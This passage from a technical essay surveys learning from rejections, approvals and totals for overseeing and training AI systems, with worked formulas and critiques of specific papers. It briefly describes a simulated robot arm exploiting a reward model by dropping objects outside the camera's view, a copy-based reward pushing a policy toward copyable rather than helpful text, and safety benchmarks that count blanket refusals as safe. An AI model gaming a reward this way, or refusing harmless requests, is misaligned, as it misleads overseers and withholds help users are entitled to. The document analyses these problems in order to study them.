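A transition matrix describes one rejection per item. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) instead models each option separately. Under its selected-completely-at-random assumption, every item for which option $k$ is wrong has the same probability $c_k$ of having $k$ rejected, whatever the item's features and right answer. An item can have several rejections or none, and $c_k$ can differ between options.

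Take 1,000 cases where C is right in 400, and reviewers reject C in 150 of the other 600, so $c_C=25\%$. Now look at 100 cases that share certain symptoms. If reviewers reject C in 10 of them, C is wrong in about 10/0.25 = 40 and right in 60. The same subtraction gives the risk. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items for which $k$ is right, then

$$R(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(x),k)\big]-(1-\pi_k)\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(x),k)\mid k\text{ rejected}\big]\Big).$$

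The first term counts every item as if $k$ were right. The second subtracts the items for which $k$ is wrong, treating the items where people rejected $k$ as a representative sample of them.

The method requires the share of cases in which each option is right, but not a transition matrix. Estimating these shares from the rejections takes a further assumption, roughly that for each option there are some kinds of case in which it is never right. On the crowd workers' labels, with three rejections per picture, the method beat nine others. Its accuracy was 42% to 44% with ten classes. With twenty classes it was 20%, compared with 8.1% for the best of the others.

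For hard questions, the cases where reviewers reject C may not be representative of all the cases where C is wrong, because reviewers reject C most readily when it is obviously wrong. If they never reject it when it is wrong but plausible, the formula counts C as right in those cases.

### Asking one specialist one question

A developer can avoid these problems by choosing the question instead of letting reviewers choose what to reject. Ishida and colleagues suggested picking a class at random and asking a worker whether the item belongs to it. Yin and colleagues adapt this method to oversee AI systems on tasks that no single expert can solve.

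Their protocol needs one specialist for each of the $K$ options. For each question, a computer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one option and so gives a complementary label. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to say that an illness is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is.

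If the specialists answer truthfully, this design makes the uniform assumption hold. Each specialist has a probability of $1/K$ of getting the question, and only the specialist for the right answer says "yes". A "no" is therefore equally likely to reject any of the $K-1$ wrong options. The specialists cannot choose which option to reject, whereas in the earlier example accuracy was unidentifiable because people habitually rejected the most absurd one.

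Let $A$ be the AI system's accuracy and $q$ the share of cases in which its answer avoids the rejected option. Right answers always avoid it and wrong answers do so with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$, so

$$q=A+(1-A)\frac{K-2}{K-1},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

With four options this is the formula $3q-2$ used earlier. The estimate is unbiased, but the factor $K-1$ also magnifies sampling error. With $n$ rejections its variance is $(A+K-2)(1-A)/n$, compared with $A(1-A)/n$ for $n$ correct labels. Matching the precision of one correct label therefore takes

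$$1+\frac{K-2}{A}$$

rejections. For a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, this is about 4. With 16 options and an accuracy of 22%, it is about 65.

Yin and colleagues also combine rejections with whatever correct labels are available. One method estimates accuracy separately from each set of labels, then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. Another finds the accuracy that makes both sets of labels most probable. The two methods gave almost the same results.

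### How well the estimates worked

The first tests used standard multiple-choice benchmarks. In one, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano answered GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Its accuracy on the whole set was 59.5%. The estimate from 120 rejections was 59.2%, but its standard deviation was 9.4 points, so the close match was partly luck. The estimate from 120 correct labels was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Over five tests on four benchmarks, the weighted combination differed from the full-data accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the correct labels alone.

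Two other datasets were closer to the intended use. In one, a language model had to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, each of which could have its own analyst. In the other, it sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. There were $K-1$ times as many rejections as correct labels.

| Estimated accuracy (%) ± standard deviation | 496 financial reports | 3,269 financial reports | Medical abstracts |
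|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 70.4 ± 1.0 |
| Rejections only | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 68.8 ± 1.1 |
| Weighted combination | 18.0 ± 6.5 | 22.6 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

The rejections alone are nearly useless on the smaller financial set, as the variance formula predicts, but almost as good as the correct labels on the medical abstracts.

No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated all the rejections from the known right answers because collecting judgments on tasks beyond human ability would have cost too much. The results confirm the mathematics and show how much data the method needs, but not whether real specialists would answer truthfully.

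Specialists could err in two ways, with opposite effects on the system's estimated accuracy. If they wrongly reject one in five of the cases that belong to them, a four-option system with 70% accuracy appears to be right only 59% of the time. The more dangerous error is failing to reject a wrong answer. For example, a case may resemble a heart attack so closely that both the AI system and the cardiologist take it for one. If specialists fail to reject half of the system's wrong answers for this reason, its estimated accuracy rises to 84%. An option without a specialist causes a similar problem, because nobody can reject it when the system wrongly chooses it.

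The protocol suits tasks where the specialists collectively know the right answer, even if none of them knows it alone, but it can't replace knowledge that the whole group lacks. If every specialist answers truthfully, a developer can ask them one after another until somebody says "yes" or only one option is left. With four options, this reveals the right answer after 2.25 questions on average. For a system with 70% accuracy, asking in turn then gives the same precision per question as the random protocol does when the analysis uses both its "yes" and "no" answers. With 16 options and 22% accuracy, asking in turn is about one and a half times as efficient.

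### Using rejections to design agents

Yin and colleagues also used rejections as a training signal in ADAS and AFlow, programs in which a language model proposes designs for an AI agent, tests them on a validation set and improves on the best-scoring ones. The score is normally accuracy against correct labels. Yin and colleagues calculated it from rejections instead, using 88 validation questions for GPQA and 120 each for mathematics problems and medical abstracts. On all three datasets, the resulting agents beat seven agent designs written by people.

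The search used two versions of the score, the raw share $q$ and the corrected estimate $(K-1)q-(K-2)$, and the main results report whichever did better. The separate results vary a good deal:

| Test accuracy (%) | ADAS, raw share | ADAS, corrected | AFlow, raw share | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

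The paper attributes the differences to the corrected score's larger variance. But on the same validation data, both scores rank agents in the same order, because one is an increasing linear function of the other, so the differences must come from chance or from how the search programs use the size of a score. Taking the better of two noisy results overstates what a developer could expect from choosing one score in advance. The comparison with human-written designs also doesn't show how much accuracy the search lost by using rejections instead of correct labels.

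The ranking argument means that a developer who only wants to find the best of several systems doesn't need the correction, as long as the rejections are uniform and all the systems answer the same questions.

### The worst of three outputs

Reward models usually learn from judgments about outputs that an AI system has written, rather than a fixed list of options. The nearest equivalent of rejecting an option is asking people which of several outputs is worst. Does the correction for complementary labels work for these answers?

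The Plackett–Luce model is the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes it as pervasive in language model training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents it as a series of choices. People choose the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the output's weight $w=e^r$, where $r$ is its reward.

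Let the outputs X, Y and Z have weights 4, 2 and 1. X comes last if people rank them Y, Z, X or Z, Y, X, which has probability

$$\frac27\times\frac15+\frac17\times\frac26=0.105.$$

The same calculation gives 0.286 for Y and 0.610 for Z. If we treat "worst" as a complementary label and "best" as the true label, the uniform correction for three options estimates each output's probability of being the best as 1 minus twice its share of rejections:

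| Output | Weight | Share of "worst" | Corrected estimate of "best" | True probability of "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0.105 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Y | 2 | 0.286 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1 | 0.610 | −0.22 | 0.14 |

The estimated probabilities add up to 1, but one is negative. The correction assumes that people who think X is best reject Y and Z equally often. Under Plackett–Luce, they put Z last two thirds of the time, because Y has twice Z's weight. The true transition matrix depends on the weights, so nobody can write it down before knowing the rewards.

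The negative number is a warning that the rejections may not be uniform. If they were uniform, no option could receive more than $1/(K-1)$ of them, which is half for three outputs, but Z receives 61%. Uneven rejections can also stay within this limit, so passing this check is only weak evidence that they are uniform.

Forward correction hides the problem because it can't produce negative probabilities. Fitted to the same data, it gives X a probability of 73%, Y 27% and Z zero, and a reward model would keep lowering Z's reward without limit. The outputs are still in the right order, which is enough to pick the best one. But as before, the wrong distances between rewards matter once a policy is trained with a KL penalty.

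The right method for this feedback is to maximize the likelihood of the "worst" judgments under Plackett–Luce itself. It recovers the weights 4, 2 and 1 from the three shares in the table. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that maximum likelihood converges for complete rankings if the reward is linear in known features. The common shortcut of splitting each ranking into pairs also converges, but it uses the data less efficiently.

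The shortcut of turning "Z is the worst" into "X beats Z" and "Y beats Z" isn't safe when people name only the worst output. If they find it by ranking the outputs from the top, the shortcut yields 5.8 wins for X over Z for every loss. The true ratio is 4, so the learned reward difference is 1.76 instead of 1.39. If they pick out the worst directly, with probability proportional to $1/w$, the shortcut is exactly right and the Plackett–Luce likelihood is wrong. The distances between rewards thus depend on how people find the worst output, which can't be determined from judgments of a single set of three outputs.

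The uniform correction would also be valid here if a computer picked one of the three outputs at random and asked the judge, "Is this the best?" Applied to the "no" answers, it would recover 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. But the judge would have to compare all three outputs to answer, and could just as easily name the best one. Random questions save effort when each needs only a narrow piece of knowledge, as with the specialists.

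A more basic problem is that people may pick the same output as the worst whether all three are right or all three are wrong, so their choice doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Even a perfect correction recovers only which output people would call the best, so it can't remove a shared preference for wrong answers that sound confident.

### Answers without a list of options

The correction contains $K$, the number of possible answers, which is undefined for an open-ended question. Choosing a very large $K$ would require too many rejections. With 1,000 options and an accuracy of 70%, it takes more than 1,400 rejections to match one correct label. Drawing a wrong answer at random would also be pointless, because nearly every possible text is an absurd answer that the system would never give. The system would avoid the rejected text every time, so its accuracy under the formula would be 100%.

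The formula requires exactly one option to be right, which usually won't be true if we fix $K$ by having the system write four answers and treating them as the options. If the system is right 70% of the time and its answers are independent, exactly one is right in 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 7.6% of cases. Even at the most favourable accuracy, 25%, this happens in only 42% of cases.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may be ill-defined for open-ended problems and suggest turning some of these problems into multiple-choice ones. For example, when a large online service fails, the engineers for each component can say that the fault is not in theirs. The options are then a fixed list again, with a specialist for each. However, the labels apply only to the category of the answer, not the answer itself. An AI system may correctly trace a fault to the payment component and still propose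 a repair that makes it worse.

People can reject a particular answer to an open-ended question. That rejection is an ordinary right-or-wrong label for the answer, so it needs no correction for $K$. The answers that nobody rejects are harder to interpret, because some are right and others are wrong in ways that reviewers missed. To estimate how many are right, we would need to know how often reviewers catch wrong answers, and whether they catch persuasive ones as often as clumsy ones.

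## What can be learned from approval alone, without any disapproval?

Answers that nobody approves are as hard to interpret as answers that nobody rejects. A user who copies an answer was presumably satisfied with it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or may have learned what she needed just by reading it. The copied answers are therefore positive examples, and the rest are unlabeled.

We call an answer good if it satisfies the user. Good answers are not always right, because people who can't solve our medical case may be as pleased with B as with C. Copying can at best show which answers satisfy people, and only under assumptions about who copies what.

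### Estimating the risk without any bad answers

Let $\pi$ be the class prior, here the share of good answers. If we had a label for every answer, the risk would be

$$R(f)=\pi\,\mathbb E_+[\ell(f(x),+)]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb E_-[\ell(f(x),-)],$$

where $\mathbb E_+$ and $\mathbb E_-$ are averages over the good and the bad answers. We have no sample of bad answers, so we can't estimate the second term directly. But all answers together are a mixture of good and bad ones, which means that

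$$\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),-)]=\pi\,\mathbb E_+[\ell(f(x),-)]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb E_-[\ell(f(x),-)].$$

Solving this for the last term and substituting the result gives the positive-unlabeled risk:

$$R(f)=\pi\,\mathbb E_+[\ell(f(x),+)]+\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),-)]-\pi\,\mathbb E_+[\ell(f(x),-)].$$

Kiryo and colleagues keep the estimate of this quantity from falling below zero. If the copied answers are a fair sample of the good ones, we can estimate everything in the quantity except $\pi$.

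Suppose 60% of all answers are good, and a classifier accepts 80% of the copied answers and 56% of all answers. The good answers it rejects make up 0.6 × 20% = 12% of all answers. The good answers it accepts make up 0.6 × 80% = 48%, so bad answers make up the remaining 8% that it accepts, and its error rate is 12% + 8% = 20%. The same calculation would give 26% if we wrongly believed that 50% of the answers were good, and 14% if we believed that 70% were.

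We can't find the class prior $\pi$ by choosing the value that minimizes the estimated risk. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* that the estimated risk reaches its minimum of zero at $\pi=1$ with a classifier that accepts everything. Some methods that learn from comparisons also need the class prior.

### Why the copy rate leaves the share of good answers open

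The overall copy rate doesn't determine how many answers are good, as the earlier example with a rate of 18% showed. Comparing copy rates across different kinds of answer narrows the range only a little. Suppose users copy 20% of all answers, and 25% of the kind they copy most often. Suppose also that the propensity, the probability that a user copies a good answer, is the same for all kinds. The propensity is then 25% if every answer of the most-copied kind is good, and higher if some are not. The overall share of good answers is therefore at most 0.20/0.25 = 80%. Every share between 20% and 80% fits the data equally well, however many answers we log.

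The weakest assumption that settles the question is irreducibility, according to Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*. It requires that the distribution of bad answers is not itself a mixture containing the distribution of good ones. If $G(S)$ and $H(S)$ are the shares of bad and good answers that belong to some kind $S$, irreducibility implies

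$$\inf_{S:\,H(S)>0}\frac{G(S)}{H(S)}=0.$$

Irreducibility requires that there be kinds of answer in which bad ones are as rare as we like compared with good ones. A stricter assumption is that some kind, called an anchor set, contains no bad answers. If the most-copied kind in our example is an anchor set, the propensity is exactly 25%, and 80% of all answers are good. With an anchor set, the error of the estimate shrinks about as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller of the two samples, but it can shrink arbitrarily slowly under irreducibility alone.

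If only 90% of answers of even the best kind are good, the true propensity is 0.25/0.9 = 27.8%, and 72% of all answers are good. The standard methods still return 80%, because they always pick the largest share that fits the data. Yao and colleagues stress that irreducibility is hard to check because doing so requires a sample of bad answers. They reduce the bias by treating the bad answers in one small, mostly good set as good, which makes it an anchor set. If the best kind makes up 5% of all answers, its bad answers are 0.5% of the total, so the share being estimated becomes 72.5% instead of 80%. The regrouped sample can only be approximate, because nobody knows which answers in the set are bad.

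Chen and colleagues avoid estimating the prior as a separate step. Their method trains a function $\Phi$, the predicted probability that an answer is good, by minimizing

$$\ln\mathbb E[\Phi(x)]-\mathbb E_+[\ln\Phi(x)].$$

Doubling $\Phi$ adds ln 2 to both terms and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss determines $\Phi$ only up to a factor. The method then sets the largest value of $\Phi$ to 1, which takes the place of estimating the prior and again assumes an anchor set. The method tolerates small violations of its assumptions. If the distribution of copied answers is within 5% of that of good answers everywhere, and at least 95% of answers of the best kind are good, then with unlimited data the classifier's error rate is within about 14 percentage points of the lowest possible.

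People also copy bad answers by mistake. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, show that the share of good answers can still be identified if, in addition, the good answers are not a mixture containing the bad ones. In our example, the least-copied kind might have a copy rate of 2%. If all answers of that kind are bad and all those of the most-copied kind are good, users copy 2% of bad answers and 25% of good ones. An overall copy rate of 20% then means that 78% of the answers are good. Nobody has to define the kinds by hand, because the score of a classifier trained to tell copied answers from the rest preserves the information about this share. But the calculation assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be copied, so it fails if people copy persuasive bad answers more often than clumsy ones.

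### When the copy rate ranks answers correctly

A reward model often doesn't need the prior. If the propensity is a constant $c$ and an answer with features $x$ is good with probability $q(x)$, then

$$P(\text{copied}\mid x)=c\,q(x).$$

An answer with a higher copy rate is also more likely to be good. As Bekker and Davis note, a classifier that treats every unlabeled item as negative therefore ranks items correctly, even though the probabilities it predicts are too low. Such a classifier also shows how many times more likely one answer is to be good than another, because $c$ cancels from the ratio of their copy rates. If a developer uses the copy rate as the reward, the unknown $c$ changes only the reward's scale, which affects the best policy in the same way as changing the strength of the KL penalty.

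The propensity may differ between prompts but be the same for all answers to one prompt. For example, satisfied users might copy half of the factual answers but only 5% of the replies in casual conversation. The learned reward still ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but its scale differs between prompts. The same difference in quality produces a reward difference ten times as large for factual questions, so a KL penalty restricts the policy much more in conversation.

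If the propensity differs between answers to the same prompt, they can be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose one answer explains a diagnosis so clearly that it satisfies 80% of users, but only 10% of those users copy it, because most need nothing more after reading it. Another answer is a ready-made letter to the insurer. It satisfies 40% of users, and 50% of those copy it. Users then copy the letter more often (20% against 8%), even though it satisfies fewer of them.

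| | Quality | Propensity | Copy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Letter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The explanation is twice as good, but users copy the letter two and a half times as often. Ranking by copies reverses the order of quality whenever the ratio of propensities exceeds the ratio of qualities. A reward model trained on these data would teach the policy to write text that people copy, whether or not it helps them more.

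*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) introduced this setting, in which the propensity $e(x)$ depends on an item's features. If we know $e(x)$, we can correct for it. Bekker and Davis describe a loss that counts each uncopied answer as bad and gives each copied answer the loss

$$\frac{1}{e(x)}\,\ell(f(x),+)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{e(x)}\Big)\,\ell(f(x),-).$$

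With a propensity of 0.1, each copied explanation counts as ten good answers and minus nine bad ones. The nine stand for the good explanations that nobody copied, which the loss has wrongly counted as bad. For a good answer, the average over copying and not copying is

$$e\Big[\frac1e\,\ell_+ +\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\ell_-\Big]+(1-e)\,\ell_-=\ell_+,$$

where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the losses for counting the answer as good and as bad. The estimate is thus unbiased, but only with the right propensities. If we assume 0.2 for the explanation instead of 0.1, its estimated quality falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

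We can sometimes rank answers correctly without knowing the propensities. Bekker and Davis discuss the case where the propensity depends only on quality and rises with it, as when people are more likely to click on an advertisement the more it interests them. The copy rate $q\,e(q)$ then also rises with quality, so ranking answers by it gives the right order, although the distances between them are distorted. The explanation and the letter don't meet this condition because the better answer has the lower propensity.

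### Copying shows only the product

When we know neither quality nor propensity, the copy rate gives us only their product. A rate of 8% could come from a quality of 0.8 and a propensity of 0.1, or the reverse. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) calls identifying both "clearly impossible in general" and therefore assumes that each is a logistic function of the features.

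This assumption helps because the product of two logistic functions has a distinctive shape. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the parameters are then identifiable if the two functions differ. Someone still has to know which function is the quality and which is the propensity, because $q\times e$ equals $e\times q$. The result also depends entirely on the assumed shape, as did the earlier attempt to infer a flip rate from three preference probabilities. A deep network doesn't impose such a restriction, because it can represent a vast range of functions.

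### Demonstrations as approvals

Positive-unlabeled learning came to reward models through robotics. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a robot's, and the robot receives a reward when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. But as the robot improves, the network is still trained to treat the robot's successes as negative examples, so it starts to rely on irrelevant details, such as the lighting. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) instead treats the demonstrations as known successes and the robot's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, and trains the network with the non-negative risk estimator.

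They tested this on a simulated walker and a simulated robot arm, using 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting an object, and 200 for stacking blocks. The arm learned to lift almost as well as the expert. At stacking, it fell short of the best possible performance but did much better than with ordinary imitation learning. During training on the lifting task, the ordinary network recognised fewer and fewer unseen expert demonstrations, while the positive-unlabeled network kept recognising all of them.

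Xu and Denil also used the method to find out where an existing reward model is reliable. They trained a classifier with the reward model's training states as positives and the robot's own experience as unlabeled data, and gave the robot no reward in states that the classifier labeled unreliable. With the reward model alone, the arm learned to drop the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. With the classifier added, the reward fell as soon as the gripper left the view.

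The class prior was chosen by trial and error. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the network classify everything as a failure, and higher values made it classify everything as a success. The true share of successes rises as the robot learns, so no fixed value can be right throughout training, as the paper acknowledges. Different values could be compared because the simulator measured each policy's true performance, which a developer can't do when nobody can judge the answers.

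In a follow-up, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from 8,000 stored episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks. In a sliding task, the average score was 214 with the positive-unlabeled loss, 173 with a loss that treated all unlabeled episodes as failures, and 312 with the true rewards. In a stacking task, the scores were 257, 232 and 300. The demonstrations were a random one-sixteenth of the successful episodes, so every success was equally likely to be chosen. This may not hold when users decide for themselves what to copy.

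*Positive-unlabeled distillation* applies a similar idea to language models. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, wanted to improve a small model without human preferences or a separate reward model. For each prompt, a stronger model writes one answer, which serves as the positive example. The small model then writes several answers of its own and scores each of them, using the stronger model's answer as a reference. If $r_k$ is the score of answer $k$ minus the score of the reference answer, the small model learns to give answer $k$ a probability proportional to

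$$\sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{r_k/\tau},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are fixed settings. With $\gamma=1$ and $\tau=1.2$, an answer that scores as high as the reference gets 81% of the probability, and one that scores 1 lower gets 19%.

Kou and colleagues prove that these probabilities rank the answers in the same order as the scores do. But the small model assigned the scores itself, and the theorem doesn't show that they match the answers' true quality. The method uses neither the positive-unlabeled risk nor a class prior. In eight tests on writing and mathematics, another language model compared the small models' answers with GPT-4o's. The small models won 43% to 61% of these comparisons after only imitating the stronger model, and 51% to 83% after the new training. The method works only if the stronger model can supply a good answer, so it needs someone or something that can already identify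 C as right.

### ImplicitRM and its four groups

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, the most direct attempt to train a reward model on approvals alone. The method is designed for clicks, copies and similar signals. It allows propensities to vary and does not need a class prior. It assumes that users copy an answer exactly when it is good and they are in a position to act, which gives four groups, depending on whether each condition holds. The last two columns show each group's probability for an uncopied answer, under two explanations of an 8% copy rate.

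| Group | Good? | User would act? | Copied? | Quality 0.8, propensity 0.1 | Quality 0.1, propensity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | no | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |

One network estimates quality, $\hat q$, and another estimates propensity, $\hat e$. Both build on the same frozen language model. In each training step, the two estimates determine the group probabilities. For an uncopied answer, for example, the probability of being positive and passive is

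$$\phi_{PP}=\frac{\hat q\,(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat q\,\hat e},$$

apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The quality network then trains on the loss

$$-(\phi_{PA}+\phi_{PP})\ln\hat q-(\phi_{NA}+\phi_{NP})\ln(1-\hat q),$$

where $\phi_{PA}$, $\phi_{NA}$ and $\phi_{NP}$ are the probabilities of the other three groups. A copied answer counts as fully good. An uncopied one counts as partly good and partly bad, in the table's first example 78% good and 22% bad. The propensity network trains in the same way on whether the user would act. The new estimates give new group probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

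### What the unbiasedness theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that the quality network's loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on true labels if the group probabilities are correct. These are the probabilities that each answer is good, given its features and whether the user copied it, so weighting the losses by them gives the right average. But calculating them requires the propensity and the quality, and the network is supposed to learn the quality.

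Training doesn't correct a wrong starting point either. Suppose the networks estimate a quality of 0.8 and a propensity of 0.1, whose product matches the copy rate of 8%. The copied answers count as good, and so do 78% of the others, so the next target for the quality is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.78 = 0.80. If the networks instead estimate a quality of 0.1 and a propensity of 0.8, only 2% of the other answers count as good, and the next target is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.10. Training leaves both solutions unchanged, along with every other pair whose product is 0.08, and even unlimited data would not favour one over another.

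The objective doesn't distinguish the two networks' roles. Swapping $\hat q$ and $\hat e$ only swaps the two losses, and the networks have the same architecture and input. If they started from identical weights, they would stay identical, and each would approach the square root of the copy rate, 0.28 in this example. Both would then rank the answers by copy rate, so the letter would still rank above the explanation. In practice, the random starting weights and the networks' tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others determine how the product is split between the two networks.

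### How the experiments simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with explicit labels. They used helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and harm severity from PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each at the median into good and bad, then hid most of the labels to imitate feedback from copying. They compared the methods by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

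| $R^2$ | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive method (uncopied means bad) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Best of 15 other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on every dataset, though another method, SelectMix, had a lower mean absolute error on the first two. With five other language models as the base, ImplicitRM's $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.19 to 0.28 higher than the naive method's.

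The paper attributes the advantage over other positive-unlabeled methods to varying propensities, but its appendix shows that the propensities didn't vary among good answers. The simulated user acts with probability $0.5^{1-Y^*}$, where $Y^*$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, so the probability is 1 for every good answer and 0.5 for every bad one. The 0.5 has no effect because users never copy bad answers. Wang and colleagues then hid or restored copies at random to reach a chosen overall copy rate among good answers. Every good answer, whether a letter or an explanation, therefore had the same propensity, as the standard methods assume.

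With a constant propensity, even the naive method should rank the answers correctly, given enough data. $R^2$ is a poor measure of ranking because it drops when predictions are too high or too low, even if their order is right. Suppose half the answers are good, users copy 10% of those, and a naive model predicts 0.1 for every good answer and 0 for every bad one. The model ranks the answers perfectly, but its $R^2$ is −0.62. This helps explain why, on UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead in $R^2$ over the naive method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of good answers and only 0.10 when they copied 90%.

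One of the paper's own tests suggests that something besides the objective contributes to the method's gain over the naive baseline. Wang and colleagues removed the positive and passive group and rescaled the other probabilities. Every uncopied answer then counts as fully bad, so the quality network's loss is identical to the naive one. Yet this version had an $R^2$ of 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.45 on UltraFeedback, while the naive baseline had 0.55 and 0.15. If the paper describes this test accurately, differences in training or tuning account for a good part of the gain.

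### From the reward model to the policy

Wang and colleagues also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They trained for 20 steps, with four answers per prompt. Another language model then judged the policies' responses to harmful requests from three safety benchmarks.

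| Safe responses (%), Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive reward model | 83.8 | 90.1 | 76.5 |
| SelectMix | 90.3 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6 | 97.1 | 88.3 |

The order was the same for the smaller policy, which has four billion parameters, and ImplicitRM scored between 89.7% and 98.7%. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have scored 100%. These benchmarks don't measure how often the policies refused harmless requests.

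Bias from a constant propensity can't explain the differences between the policies. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation, so if the naive rewards were the true qualities multiplied by a constant, it would train the same policy from either. ImplicitRM's reward model must therefore have learned more from the finite data, for whatever reason. GRPO also removes the bias in the paper's motivating example, in which users copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation, because that propensity varies between prompts. These experiments don't test the harder case, where propensity varies between answers to the same prompt.

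### Finding out who copies what

Copying data alone gives only the product of two probabilities: that an answer satisfies the user, and that a satisfied user copies it. Knowing either one gives the other. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) writes the second, the propensity, as the labeling probability divided by the probability of being positive. A developer could estimate the probability of being positive by asking a random sample of users whether an answer satisfied them. If 80% say yes to explanations like ours and 8% copy them, the propensity is 0.1, and the developer can apply that figure to the much larger number of similar answers that nobody was asked about.

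Bekker and Davis mention a method for cases where the propensity depends only on a few known features. It alternates between fitting the propensity and fitting the classifier, much as ImplicitRM does. This restriction would be plausible if, say, only the type of question and the length of the answer affected copying. But people would use the explanation and the letter differently even if both were equally long.

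Real behaviour may also contain more information than a single click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) combined implicit feedback with explicit preferences from workers on 695 pairs of answers. Implicit feedback, especially mouse movement, made reward models much better at predicting which answer people preferred. Two large language models that judged the pairs without training on them were right only 53% and 55% of the time. With this design, the developer can learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction from the workers' explicit judgments instead of assuming it. However, this requires some disapproval, since each preference also identifies the answer that the worker liked less.

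## Can totals and averages reveal the quality of single items?

An approval concerns one answer, but a total, such as an AI system's three right answers to four questions, covers several at once. Anyone who counts right answers by hand has already judged each of them, so totals matter mainly when they come about in another way. An exam website may return only an overall score, and a hospital may publish how many patients recovered without saying which. (The share of people who prefer an output is something else, because it averages over judges, not outputs.)

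### One stand-in label for the whole bag

Suppose a bag contains $k$ items that are independent draws from one population. A share $a$ of the items in the bag is positive, compared with a share $p$ of the population. The bag then contains $ka$ positives. Take one item with features $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. The other $k-1$ items contribute $(k-1)p$ positives on average, whatever $x$ is, so

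$$\mathbb E[ka\mid x]=P(y=1\mid x)+(k-1)p.$$

The quantity $ka-(k-1)p$ therefore equals, on average, the probability that the item is positive. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a stand-in label for every item in the bag.

If our AI system is right half the time overall, then $k=4$, $p=0.5$ and $a=0.75$, and each of the four answers receives the label 4 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The wrong answer also receives 1.5, although no true label exceeds 1. The labels are correct only on average over many bags:

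| Right answers in the bag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each answer | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability if this answer is right | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Probability if this answer is wrong | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

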